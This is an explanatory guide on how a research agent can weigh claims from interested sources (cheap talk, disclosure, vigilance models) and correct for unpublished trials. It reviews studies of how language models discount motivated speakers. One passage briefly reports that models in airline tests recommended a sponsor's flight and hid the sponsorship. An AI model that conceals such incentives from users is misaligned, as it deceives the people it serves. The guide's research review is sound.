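By the same arithmetic, an interested source can be very convincing when it says something against its own interest. Mars states on its website that the main result of COSMOS was not statistically significant. If the result had been significant, Mars would have had every reason to say so, and would have written the opposite only by mistake, perhaps one time in a thousand. If the result was not significant, Mars might have admitted it half the time and otherwise left it out. The likelihood ratio is then 500, and an agent that started at even odds should be 99.8 per cent sure that the result was not significant. The same statement from a disinterested reporter who sometimes misreads tables would be weaker evidence.

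An admission can be rare and still have a high ratio. If only one in twenty companies with a disappointing product said so, the admission would still be strong evidence, provided that companies with good products almost never said the same.

The admission supports only what Mars admitted. It adds little support for the five favourable figures on the same page, which Mars would have wanted to publish anyway. A company may concede a small fault to make the rest of its page more believable. A concession that does the company no harm, or that tells readers only what they all already know, deserves no special credit.

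An agent can also misidentify a source's interest. When an AI company warns that its new model is dangerously capable, it is also advertising the model's capability, even though the warning looks like an admission. Before the agent treats the warning as a statement against the company's interest, it should work out what the company would lose if readers believed it.

### What vague praise can convey

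Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a biased source can convey when lying carries no direct penalty, a setting economists call cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that a biased sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

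Exact figures fail because each side anticipates the other. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and an adviser wants clients to think a product is 0.12 better than it is. If clients believed every figure, the adviser would rate a 0.50 product at 0.62. If clients expected this and subtracted 0.12, the adviser would say 0.74, and so on.

A coarser message, which gives only the range that a product's quality falls in, can still be credible. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for a simple case in which every quality is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome. Each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. With *b* at 0.12, there is room for only two ranges, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. A client who hears "poor" assumes the middle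 of the lower range, 0.13, and one who hears "good" assumes 0.63. An adviser whose product is worth exactly 0.26 wants the client to think 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63, so either message suits the adviser equally well. Below 0.26 the adviser does better by saying "poor", and above it by saying "good", so the adviser has no reason to lie in either case.

With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can credibly distinguish seven ranges. The number falls to four at 0.04 and three at 0.08, and from 0.25 upwards the adviser's words convey nothing. The ranges are also unequal, and the unwelcome message is more precise, much as an admission is more informative than a boast. "Poor" places the product in a range covering 0.26 of the scale, while "good" places it in one covering 0.74.

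The adviser in this example wants to exaggerate only slightly and would not want a client to mistake a terrible product for an excellent one. That may describe a consultant who hopes for repeat business. A seller who wants every buyer to think as highly of the product as possible will always say "good", so the word carries no information. An agent can therefore treat "world-class", "leading" and "outstanding" on a product page as much the same message. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk describes the two limiting cases. The speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, but talk conveys nothing if one side's gain is the other's loss.

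People do not follow the theory exactly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which senders often revealed more than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives, and others in which receivers trusted messages too little.

Language models depart from the theory even further when they are the senders. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a number, a bias and a payoff rule, and asked each for a message to the receiver. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 82 per cent of the information about the number, compared with the 18 per cent the theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A receiver who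 knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true number, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

AI-written sales copy may not be easy to correct. Real pages do not include a numerical measure of their bias, and in the airline tests described earlier, models often recommended the sponsor's flight and hid the sponsorship.

### What silence means

An agent can learn from what a company leaves out. The software company in the first example stays silent 5 per cent of the time if its product is better and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. Of 25 silent companies, 5 would have the better product, so silence should lower the agent's estimate that the product is better from 50 per cent to 20. Silence is much stronger evidence than the boast, which raised the estimate only to 54 per cent.

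Economists' models of disclosure assume that a source can withhold information but cannot lie about it, whereas models of cheap talk let it send any message, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. Audited accounts and certified test results come close to the disclosure case.

Suppose five companies have certified test scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers know this but not which company got which score. If nobody publishes, buyers assume an average of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. Buyers then assume the silent companies average 2, so the company with 3 publishes. The average for the remaining two is 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops at the worst company, which has nothing to gain by publishing but whose score buyers can infer from its silence.

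*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the conditions: disclosure must be free, and the audience must know that the source has the information. If publishing costs something, companies with middling results may not publish them. If the audience is unsure whether a company ran a test, the company's silence could mean that it has no results.

An agent can often check the second condition. Suppose a company publishes good test results and hides bad ones, and its product is equally likely to be good or bad. If the company certainly tested the product, silence means that the result was bad. If there was a 60 per cent chance that it ran the test, the probability that the product is good after silence is 29 per cent (0.4 ÷ 1.4). If the chance of a test was only 10 per cent, that probability is 47 per cent, so silence is almost uninformative.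 Evidence that the test took place, such as a registry entry or a mention in an earlier announcement, can therefore make silence a sign that the result was bad.

The paper applies the same logic to the age of information. When certifying a date costs something, sources with recent observations certify the date and those with old ones don't. An agent that finds an undated performance figure therefore has some reason to suspect the figure is old.

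A comparison can also hide an omission. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a review of these models, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. Even if the chart is accurate, a buyer should ask which competitors are missing. An agent should ask the same about a table of benchmark scores published by the company with the top score.

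In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. The senders' guesses about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from it.

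Reading the rival's website as well may not solve the problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition is generally not enough for a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though a sophisticated one who knows what the facts concern and what the parties want may not need it. Two software companies might both leave out a security problem that their products share, and an agent that didn't know to ask about security would not notice.

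If agents became very good at discounting interested sources, some sources might publish less. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who earns more from some products than from others and discloses information to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. If buyers can see which products those are, the steering stops working, and the seller may disclose less. This is a theoretical result about one kind of seller, and it gives an individual agent no reason to ignore a motive it has already found.

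### A model of the listener

The likelihood-ratio account doesn't specify where the probability of a false claim comes from. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) derives it from the speaker's motives. In the model, a listener imagines how a speaker with given motives would choose his words, then infers the truth from the words he chose. In the main example, someone recommends a credit card and may earn a referral bonus.

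| Symbol | Meaning | Credit-card example |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | The utterance, or what the speaker says | "Get this card" |
| *a* | An action open to the listener, from the set *A* | Getting the card, or not |
| Rₗ(*a*) | The listener's reward from the action | How good the card is for her |
| Rₛ(*a*) | The speaker's own reward from the action | The referral bonus |
| λ | The speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic) | How much he cares about her interests |
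| π | The probability that a listener who takes the words literally chooses an action | Whether she gets the card if she simply believes him |
| β | How reliably the speaker picks the words that serve his aims | Higher values mean fewer poor choices |

The speaker values each action at a weighted average of the two rewards:

value of *a* = λRₗ(*a*) + (1 − λ)Rₛ(*a*)

He then tends to choose the words that lead to valuable actions:

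P(*u*) ∝ exp{β × Σ π(*a* | *u*) × [λRₗ(*a*) + (1 − λ)Rₛ(*a*)]}

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum runs over all the actions in *A*. The vigilant listener does not know Rₗ, Rₛ or λ for certain. She has a prior belief about each, written P(Rₗ), P(Rₛ) and P(λ), and updates her view of her own reward by Bayes' theorem:

P(Rₗ | *u*) ∝ Σ P(*u* | Rₛ, Rₗ, λ, *A*) × P(Rₛ) × P(Rₗ) × P(λ)

This sum runs over the possible values of the speaker's reward and benevolence, so the listener weights each possible motive by how plausible she finds it.

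In a simplified version of the model, the card is worth either +1 or −1 to the listener, with equal probability, and getting no card is worth 0 to both people. The bonus is worth 1 to the speaker, β is 3, and a literal listener gets the card only if the speaker recommends it. A close friend has a benevolence of 0.8 and a stranger has 0.2, and the listener knows these values.

| Speaker | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Probability that the card is good |
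|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no bonus | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| Friend, bonus | 95% | 14% | 87% |
| Stranger, no bonus | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Stranger, bonus | 95% | 86% | 53% |

The stranger with a bonus behaves almost exactly like the software company, recommending the card nearly as often when it is bad as when it is good. The same bonus lowers the friend's credibility by 5 points and the stranger's by 12. This difference is the model's main prediction, that an incentive matters less when the speaker cares about the listener.

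Oktar and colleagues assume in this model that the stranger's reward and the listener's reward are independent, so a card with a large bonus for the stranger is no more likely to be bad for the listener. The bonus still weakens the recommendation because it gives another explanation for why the stranger made it. They compare this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. The sprinkler could explain the water, so rain becomes less likely, even if someone switched the sprinkler on at random.

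They tested the predictions on 77 American adults, who rated a credit card after imagining a recommendation from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner whose bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted people more if they considered them altruistic, and trusted everyone less as the bonus grew. The bonus reduced trust less when participants thought the person more altruistic, but this effect was small (an estimate of 0.05, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.09). Some ratings for strangers fell below the neutral point, meaning that participants took the advice as a sign that the card might be worse than others. The simulations could not have produced these negative ratings because they did not allow for harmful cards.

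Oktar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who learned that a scientist was tied to a lobby interpreted his misleading evidence more accurately. Knowing about an interest can help people read the content better, as well as make them trust the speaker less.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out competence, which is its largest omission for a research agent. It treats a devoted friend who knows nothing about credit cards as an excellent adviser. If his guesses are no better than a coin toss, his recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1, however kind he is. Oktar and colleagues asked participants to rate each character's competence, but their equations do not use it. An agent has to account for competence separately, since a company like Mars can be both expert and interested.

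The speaker in the model also assumes his audience will take him literally. Real marketers know that readers discount advertising, and write accordingly. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests whether agents can be misled by advisers, cites evidence that people are not vigilant towards speakers who anticipate this discounting and exploit it.

The model also doesn't include a penalty for lying. A listed company that could be sued over a false sales figure is more believable about that figure than its selfishness alone would suggest. An agent could represent this by lowering Rₛ for false statements, but it would have to estimate how likely the company is to get caught.

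The 2024 experiment tested the direction of the model's predictions in one setting. Oktar and colleagues had not yet fitted the equations to the participants' answers, and they expected other topics to need different assumptions about how the speaker's interests relate to the listener's.

### Whether language models discount motivated speakers

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu and colleagues used this model as a standard for judging language models in three experiments, which moved from a simple game to real advertising.

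The game tested whether models distinguish advice from information they happen to see. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. Player 1 saw an easy version, and Player 2 saw a harder version with the same answer. After guessing, Player 2 received either advice from Player 1, which did not have to be honest, or a "spied" copy of Player 1's actual guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards the spied guess than towards the advice, as people do. Both models also moved further when the players shared rewards than when they competed.

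Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to influence. In three of the four conditions with this reasoning, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way towards Player 1's number, whereas people moved 34 per cent of the way for advice and 37 per cent for spied guesses. Some of this may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right only 18 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people, so they had more to gain from a player with an easier image. But they generally did not move less when their first guess was correct.

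The next experiment used written scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine. Each scenario paired four characters of differing closeness with four possible incentives for recommending an option, making 16 combinations. For each combination, a language model rated how good the recommended option was. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each character was and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues put the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model and correlated its predictions with the language model's ratings of the options.

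The average correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 for the four leading models that answered without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Their ratings also correlated with people's at 0.92 to 0.94. Three reasoning models did worse, at 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Small open models ranged from 0.29 to 0.61.

DeepSeek-R1's average hides a large difference between a correlation of 0.79 when the model was itself the listener and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation. In the Helping role, the speaker's motives had no sensible effect on its answers. This matters because research agents nearly always read on someone else's behalf. The two OpenAI reasoning models also did worse when helping a user, though only by about 0.1.

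The scenarios made motives easy to notice. Each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, so it could compare the same recommendation with a large incentive and with none. An agent reading a product page sees only one version and has to notice the incentive itself.

In the last experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product, the trustworthiness of the channel and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

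The researchers then added a sentence asking the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly. The highest was 0.31, up from about zero, for GPT-4o answering directly on a user's behalf. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so even with this prompt the rational model did not explain about 90 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 17 per cent in the scenarios.

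The models did worse on longer adverts. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one condition was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest. Wu and colleagues think extra detail distracts the models from the speaker's motives, which would be a problem for agents that read whole reports.

### What these correlations measure

The correlation measures whether a model's opinion of a product follows from its own opinions about the channel's trustworthiness and incentives. None of these figures shows whether the model was right about the product, because nobody tested the 300 products. A model that trusted untrustworthy channels could score highly if it consistently believed their claims.

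A correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings. Suppose the rational model predicts scores of 40, 50 and 60 for three products and a language model gives 80, 85 and 90. The correlation is 1, although the language model rates all three far too high. A model that gave 5, 10 and 15 would also have a correlation of 1. The added sentence could therefore have made models more consistent without making them better at telling good products from bad, which a later section treats as a matter of sensitivity and response bias.

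Low correlations are ambiguous too. The rational model uses only trust and incentives, but an advert also describes the product, and a sensible reader would take the description into account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have drawn on information about competence that the rational model lacks. The adverts also varied less than the scenarios. Every channel had a sponsorship deal, and if a model gave most channels similar scores for trust and incentive, there would have been little variation in those scores for its product ratings to correlate with.

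The drop from about 0.9 to below 0.2 is still too large to dismiss, and the improvement from a single sentence suggests that the models had partly overlooked motives they could reason about. But much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, and a designer who wants to know whether a prompt improves an agent's conclusions needs a test with known answers.

### How models read motives

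The rational model takes trust as an input, so a language model could combine its beliefs perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if it misjudges the speaker. In the credit-card example, raising the stranger's benevolence from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the probability that the card is good from 53 to 60 per cent, with the words and bonus unchanged. Xiaoyan Wu, who took no part in the experiments above, led two studies from autumn 2026 that suggest language models judge speakers more charitably than people do.

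In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either stays silent or reports the colleague to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales.

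The models' ratings broadly matched people's on which choices showed good character but differed on why he acted. On average, the models rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower, and his wish to harm or humiliate someone 1.07 points lower. In the smaller group, people rated a doctor who reported the fraud 0.66 points higher on hostility than one who kept quiet, but no higher on desire to help. Every model rated the doctor who reported it higher on desire to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

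Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the same story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated him less self-interested (by 0.10 to 1.46 points) and less hostile (by 0.08 to 1.71 points) than people did.

Wu and Shi also asked whether models detect malice without reporting it. They examined Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose internal activity they could read, using probes trained on short texts with stated motives. For duty and concern for others, the model's rating was clearly stronger than the internal signal. For self-interest and hostility, the internal signal was about as weak as the rating, so Gemma did not seem to detect more than it reported. Asking a model to be franker about bad motives might therefore not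 help much, because it may have little to report. However, the probes detect only one kind of signal in one fairly small model, and the researchers could not examine the Claude models this way.

Human answers are an imperfect standard here because the doctor is fictional and has no true motive, so the models' kinder reading may be as reasonable as the human one. A whistleblower's interest is also less obvious than an advertiser's. The models were not always kinder than people. In a similar story about an insurance employee, every Gemma completion in which the employee stayed silent gave self-interest as the motive, compared with 81 per cent of people's answers.

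Gemma did infer hostility when the story included a reason for it. When asked to complete a sentence about why the employee had acted, Gemma named a hostile motive in at most 1 per cent of completions, while people did so in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers. Gemma's share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the employee held a grudge against his colleagues. It was 7 per cent or less when they instead added a neutral sentence of the same length about moving an armchair.

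If interests work the same way as grudges, a model may account for a sponsor that the text names but overlook one that it has to infer. An agent could then benefit from putting the funder's name beside the claim in its notes, instead of leaving it in a disclosure several pages below. The note should state the relevant fact neutrally, as in "Mars donated the capsules and part of the funding", because wording such as "Mars wants to sell more chocolate" also steers the model toward a conclusion.

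## Allowing for results that were never published

An agent can judge every paper it reads correctly and still reach the wrong answer, because some results are never published. Suppose 20 trials of a supplement found a benefit and 20 found none. If journals publish all the positive trials but only a quarter of the null ones, an agent that finds every paper sees 20 positive trials and 5 null ones. It would conclude that 80 per cent of the trials found a benefit, when only 50 per cent did.

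An agent that knew the publication rate could correct for it. Dividing the 5 null papers by 0.25 gives 20 null trials, which restores the balance. (The answer would still be approximate. If each null trial has a one-in-four chance of publication, 3 or 7 papers would be unsurprising, and the agent would then estimate 12 or 28 null trials.) But the agent usually has only the 25 papers, and they are compatible with very different rates:

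| Share of null trials published | Null trials actually run | Share of all trials that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 80% |
| 50% | 10 | 67% |
| 25% | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 50 | 29% |

Measuring how often trials go unpublished requires a list of all trials, published or not, and most fields have no such list. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the name "file drawer problem" to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who used it in 1979. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance.

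### Why reading more papers may not help

Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, argue that an agent can do worse by reading more of a biased literature. In their model, a treatment does nothing, but each paper still has a probability of ½ + *b* of reporting a benefit, and the agent sides with the majority. After *t* papers, the probability of a wrong answer is roughly

Φ(*b*√*t* ÷ σ), where σ² = (½ + *b*)(½ − *b*)

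and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This approaches 1 as *t* grows. In their simulation, when 60 per cent of papers were positive, the error rate rose from 61 per cent to 81 per cent by the twentieth paper.

The model makes the strong assumption that most papers on a useless treatment report a benefit. If 5 per cent of trials of such a treatment came out positive by chance, missing papers alone would create a positive majority only if journals published fewer than one in 19 of the null trials. Usually, some of the published trials would also have to present a null result as positive. Counting positive and null papers is crude too, because it gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as one of 20,000.

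Sun and Guo also tested an agent on 140 questions drawn from Cochrane reviews. For half of the questions, the review had found no effect. As the agent's budget grew from 3 searches of medical abstracts to 20, its accuracy on these no-effect questions fell from 47 to 40 per cent. Its overall accuracy went from 64 to 61 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet answered 43 per cent of the no-effect questions correctly from memory and 31 per cent after reading ten abstracts.

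Their remedy is to stop searching once the agent's conclusion stops changing. This raised accuracy on the no-effect questions from 40 to 61 per cent and lowered it on the others from 83 to 77. That is an improvement, but stopping early doesn't recover any of the missing trials, and in the *DRNoise* tests described earlier, agents that stopped early often accepted a false claim. An agent that has read a dozen similar abstracts would probably gain more by looking somewhere else, such as a trial registry.

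### Selective reporting within a trial

Researchers can also leave results out of the trials they publish. If they measure ten independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If they report one significant outcome and omit the other nine, readers see only a successful test.

Researchers can choose among several results even when they measure a single outcome, because they can define it in different ways. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 and the P value from below .001 to .89. The original researchers could therefore have reported anything from a large effect to little or none, though nobody showed that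 they had picked a favourable definition.

An agent can look for this by comparing the paper with the trial's registry entry. According to Prieto and colleagues, the primary outcomes differ in about a third of trials, either because the researchers switched outcomes, as described earlier, or because they measured the outcome at a different time. In a 2009 study they cite, 19 of the 23 mismatches that could be assessed favoured a significant result. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found a weaker pattern in acupuncture trials, where 25 of 64 had mismatches and 15 of those favoured a significant result.

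A mismatch doesn't prove bias. The COSMOS researchers widened their primary outcome during the trial, but they disclosed the change, gave a reason for it and showed that the original definition led to the same answer. An agent should look for these three things before treating a change as suspicious.

Often a trial's published results can't be compared with its registry entry. Of the 322 acupuncture trials Won and colleagues started with, only 64, a fifth, had both a registry entry from before or soon after the trial began and a clear primary outcome.

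### Antidepressant trials in journals and at the regulator

The best evidence on missing results comes from antidepressant trials, because companies must report their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. The FDA receives each trial's plan in advance, so a company can't easily hide a failed trial from it or change the planned outcome measure afterwards. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 drugs with the journal articles about the same trials in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

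*Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* gives counts for 74 antidepressant trials that the FDA reviewed. The FDA judged 38 positive, and companies published 37 of those. Companies never published 22 of the other 36, published 11 as positive and published 3 as negative. As a result, 94 per cent of the trials in journals appeared positive, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's files. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third too high.

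The correction from the supplement example would have failed here. Companies published 14 of the 36 negative trials, or 39 per cent, but 11 of those 14 looked positive. An agent that knew the publication rate would divide the 3 papers that looked negative by 0.39 and estimate about 8 negative trials instead of 36.

Selective reporting also affected drugs with no missing trials. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, yet its effect was 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

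Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, in a paper with the same main title. The FDA judged 15 of 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 were published as negative (47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs). The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 at the FDA, which is half the inflation found for the older drugs. There was no inflation when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They credit new laws on registering trials and a change in what researchers consider acceptable. However, four drugs of one type are a small sample.

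The average hides large differences between the drugs. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the journals and the FDA agreed almost exactly. For vilazodone, the company published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones. An agent could read both published papers very carefully and find nothing wrong with them.

Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a joint paper, which combined them, changed how the analysis handled patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the results the FDA had reported, they found an effect of 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, treat such pooling as a form of reporting bias in its own right. An agent that finds a pooled paper should therefore look for each trial's own result.

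*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* follows 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, through each stage:

| Stage | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's judgement | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Trials that were published | 52 | 25 | 68% |
| After papers omitted or switched outcomes | 62 | 15 | 81% |
| After spin in the abstract | 67 | 10 | 87% |

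An agent that checks abstracts for spin can undo only the last of these steps.

### Searching registries and regulators

Finding the missing trials is the best correction, because it replaces an assumption about their results with data. An agent can search ClinicalTrials.gov for completed trials of a treatment, then look for their results in the registry, in journals and, for approved drugs, in the FDA's published reviews.

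This works only if someone registered the trial. None of the six unpublished trials in the 2022 follow-up is listed there with a registry number, so an agent would have needed the FDA's reviews to find them. Those reviews mostly cover trials from before approval, and they deal with drugs that companies wanted to sell in the US, so they would be no help with a cocoa supplement.

The agent should also not assume that a trial is unpublished because its registry entry doesn't link to a paper. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 750 trials with published results and found that only 58 per cent of their registry entries linked to the article. Only 37 per cent of the abstracts included the registration number. An agent that treated every unlinked trial as unpublished would have been wrong about 312 of the 750. Turner and colleagues matched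 trials to papers by drug, dose, duration and number of patients in each group, and an agent can do the same.

A registry can be useful even without results. If it lists all 40 supplement trials and the agent finds 25 papers, 15 trials are missing. The share of positive trials must be between 50 per cent, if all 15 were null, and 88 per cent, if all were positive. The lower end is more likely, because in the original antidepressant study the FDA had judged only one of the 23 unpublished trials positive.

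### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

When nobody has a list of the trials that were run, statisticians try to infer the missing ones from the published ones. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and journals publish only significant benefits. In a trial of about 180 patients, the estimated effect must be at least 0.29 to be significant, and the estimates that meet this threshold average 0.39. Nearly all trials of 1,600 patients are significant, and their estimates average 0.20. The small published trials therefore show about twice the effect of the large ones.

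A funnel plot can reveal missing trials by plotting each trial's effect against its precision. If no trials are missing, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with the small trials scattered widely and the large ones close together. If the unfavourable small trials are missing, one side of the wide end is empty. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by fitting a line to see whether less precise trials report larger effects.

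Both methods assume that only selective publication links a trial's size to its result. They also need many trials of different sizes. *Adjustment for reporting bias* shows funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 older antidepressants, and none looks lopsided, even though the FDA's files prove that results were missing. This is probably because there were only 51 published trials, about four per drug. A symmetrical funnel is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

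Trim-and-fill estimates what the result would be if the funnel were symmetrical. It removes the most extreme small trials, finds the centre of the rest, then puts the removed trials back along with a mirror image of each. If the centre is 0.2 and three small trials at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have no counterparts, it adds trials at −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The method assumes that the missing results are the most unfavourable ones. If the funnel is lopsided for some other reason, the trials it adds don't correspond to any that were run.

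Sun and Guo tried trim-and-fill on the papers their agent had retrieved. Compared with the agent after 20 searches, it raised accuracy on the no-effect questions from 40 to 54 per cent, but lowered accuracy on questions about treatments that worked by more, from 83 to 61 per cent. The test was harsh because they gave the method only the direction of each result, not its size, and could apply it to only three-quarters of the questions.

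### Selection models, p-curve and model averaging

A selection model estimates the treatment's effect and the publication rate together. If the true effect is 0.2 and each trial has 180 patients, about 27 per cent of trials should be significant. If 59 per cent of the published trials are significant, one possible explanation is that journals publish non-significant trials at a quarter of the rate of significant ones. However, a true effect of 0.33 with no missing trials would also produce 59 per cent. Distinguishing between these explanations requires details such as a sudden drop in the number of papers with P values just above .05, which can be detected only with many trials. The model also assumes that publication depends on significance in the way the statistician specified. The estimate can be wrong if companies hide trials for other reasons or switch outcomes.

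A p-curve uses only significant results, so the number of missing null results doesn't affect it. If a treatment does nothing, P values are spread evenly, and a fifth of the significant ones should fall below .01. If the treatment works, more of them should. In the example with a true effect of 0.2, about 40 per cent would. The method assumes that each P value comes from the test the researchers planned and that all significant results are equally likely to be published. It can fail when researchers try several analyses until one gives a significant result, and it tends to overestimate the average effect when the true effect varies between studies. The 11 antidepressant trials that were published as positive would have supplied misleading P values.

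Instead of choosing a single method, a statistician can average the results of several models, weighting each by how well it predicted the data. The models can differ in whether they assume there is an effect and whether they assume studies are missing. If a model with no missing studies gives 0.4 and has a weight of 0.3, a selection model gives 0.2 with a weight of 0.5, and a model with no effect has a weight of 0.2, the average is 0.12 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.22. The average is wrong if all the models are wrong, and with few studies, the weights depend heavily on how plausible the statistician considered each model beforehand.

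### When a correction overshoots

Real differences between studies can look like publication bias. Small trials often enrol sicker patients or treat them more intensively, and these patients may benefit more. Researchers who expect a large effect also plan smaller trials, because they need fewer patients to detect it.

Suppose several trials of 100 severely ill patients find an effect of 0.5 and several trials of 400 mildly ill patients find 0.2, and that every trial is published and every result is correct. One common correction draws a line through the results and extends it to an imaginary trial with no random error. The standard errors here are about 0.2 and 0.1, so the line runs from 0.5 through 0.2 to −0.1. This would lead the agent to conclude that the drug does slight harm, although it helps both groups. Before an agent runs any of these corrections, it should check whether the small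 and large trials studied similar patients and gave similar treatment.

An agent can also overcorrect by discounting a result once because a company paid for it and again for missing studies. Oostrom found that drugs look better in trials sponsored by their makers mainly because trials with unfavorable results go unpublished, so the two discounts may correct for much of the same bias.

Since each method fails in different circumstances, the agent should report the uncorrected estimate alongside two or three corrected ones and explain any large gap between them. If all the estimates are in the same direction, the conclusion is fairly safe. The agent can also give extra weight to large trials registered in advance, because it is hard to leave a trial as large as COSMOS unpublished without anyone noticing.

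### How well AI systems do these tasks

Language models are already good at comparing versions of a registry entry. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini to compare the outcomes that 150 trials first registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with those in their latest entries. The system found 96 per cent of the removed outcomes, 98 per cent of the added ones and every switch between primary and secondary. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

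A system that flags every change would flag too much, though. Human raters found some change in 696 of the 829 outcomes that appeared in both versions. Only 13 per cent of the original outcomes were completely defined, so many of the changes just filled in missing details. An agent should pay most attention to outcomes that disappear, change rank or change definition.

Comparing a registry entry with a journal article is harder, because the article may describe the same outcome in different words. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this. The user chooses what to compare, the software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they match. The tool quotes the passages so the user can check its judgement. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating its accuracy. They also cite a survey in which only 34 per cent of reviewers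 for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years, so an agent can't assume that peer reviewers have made the comparison.

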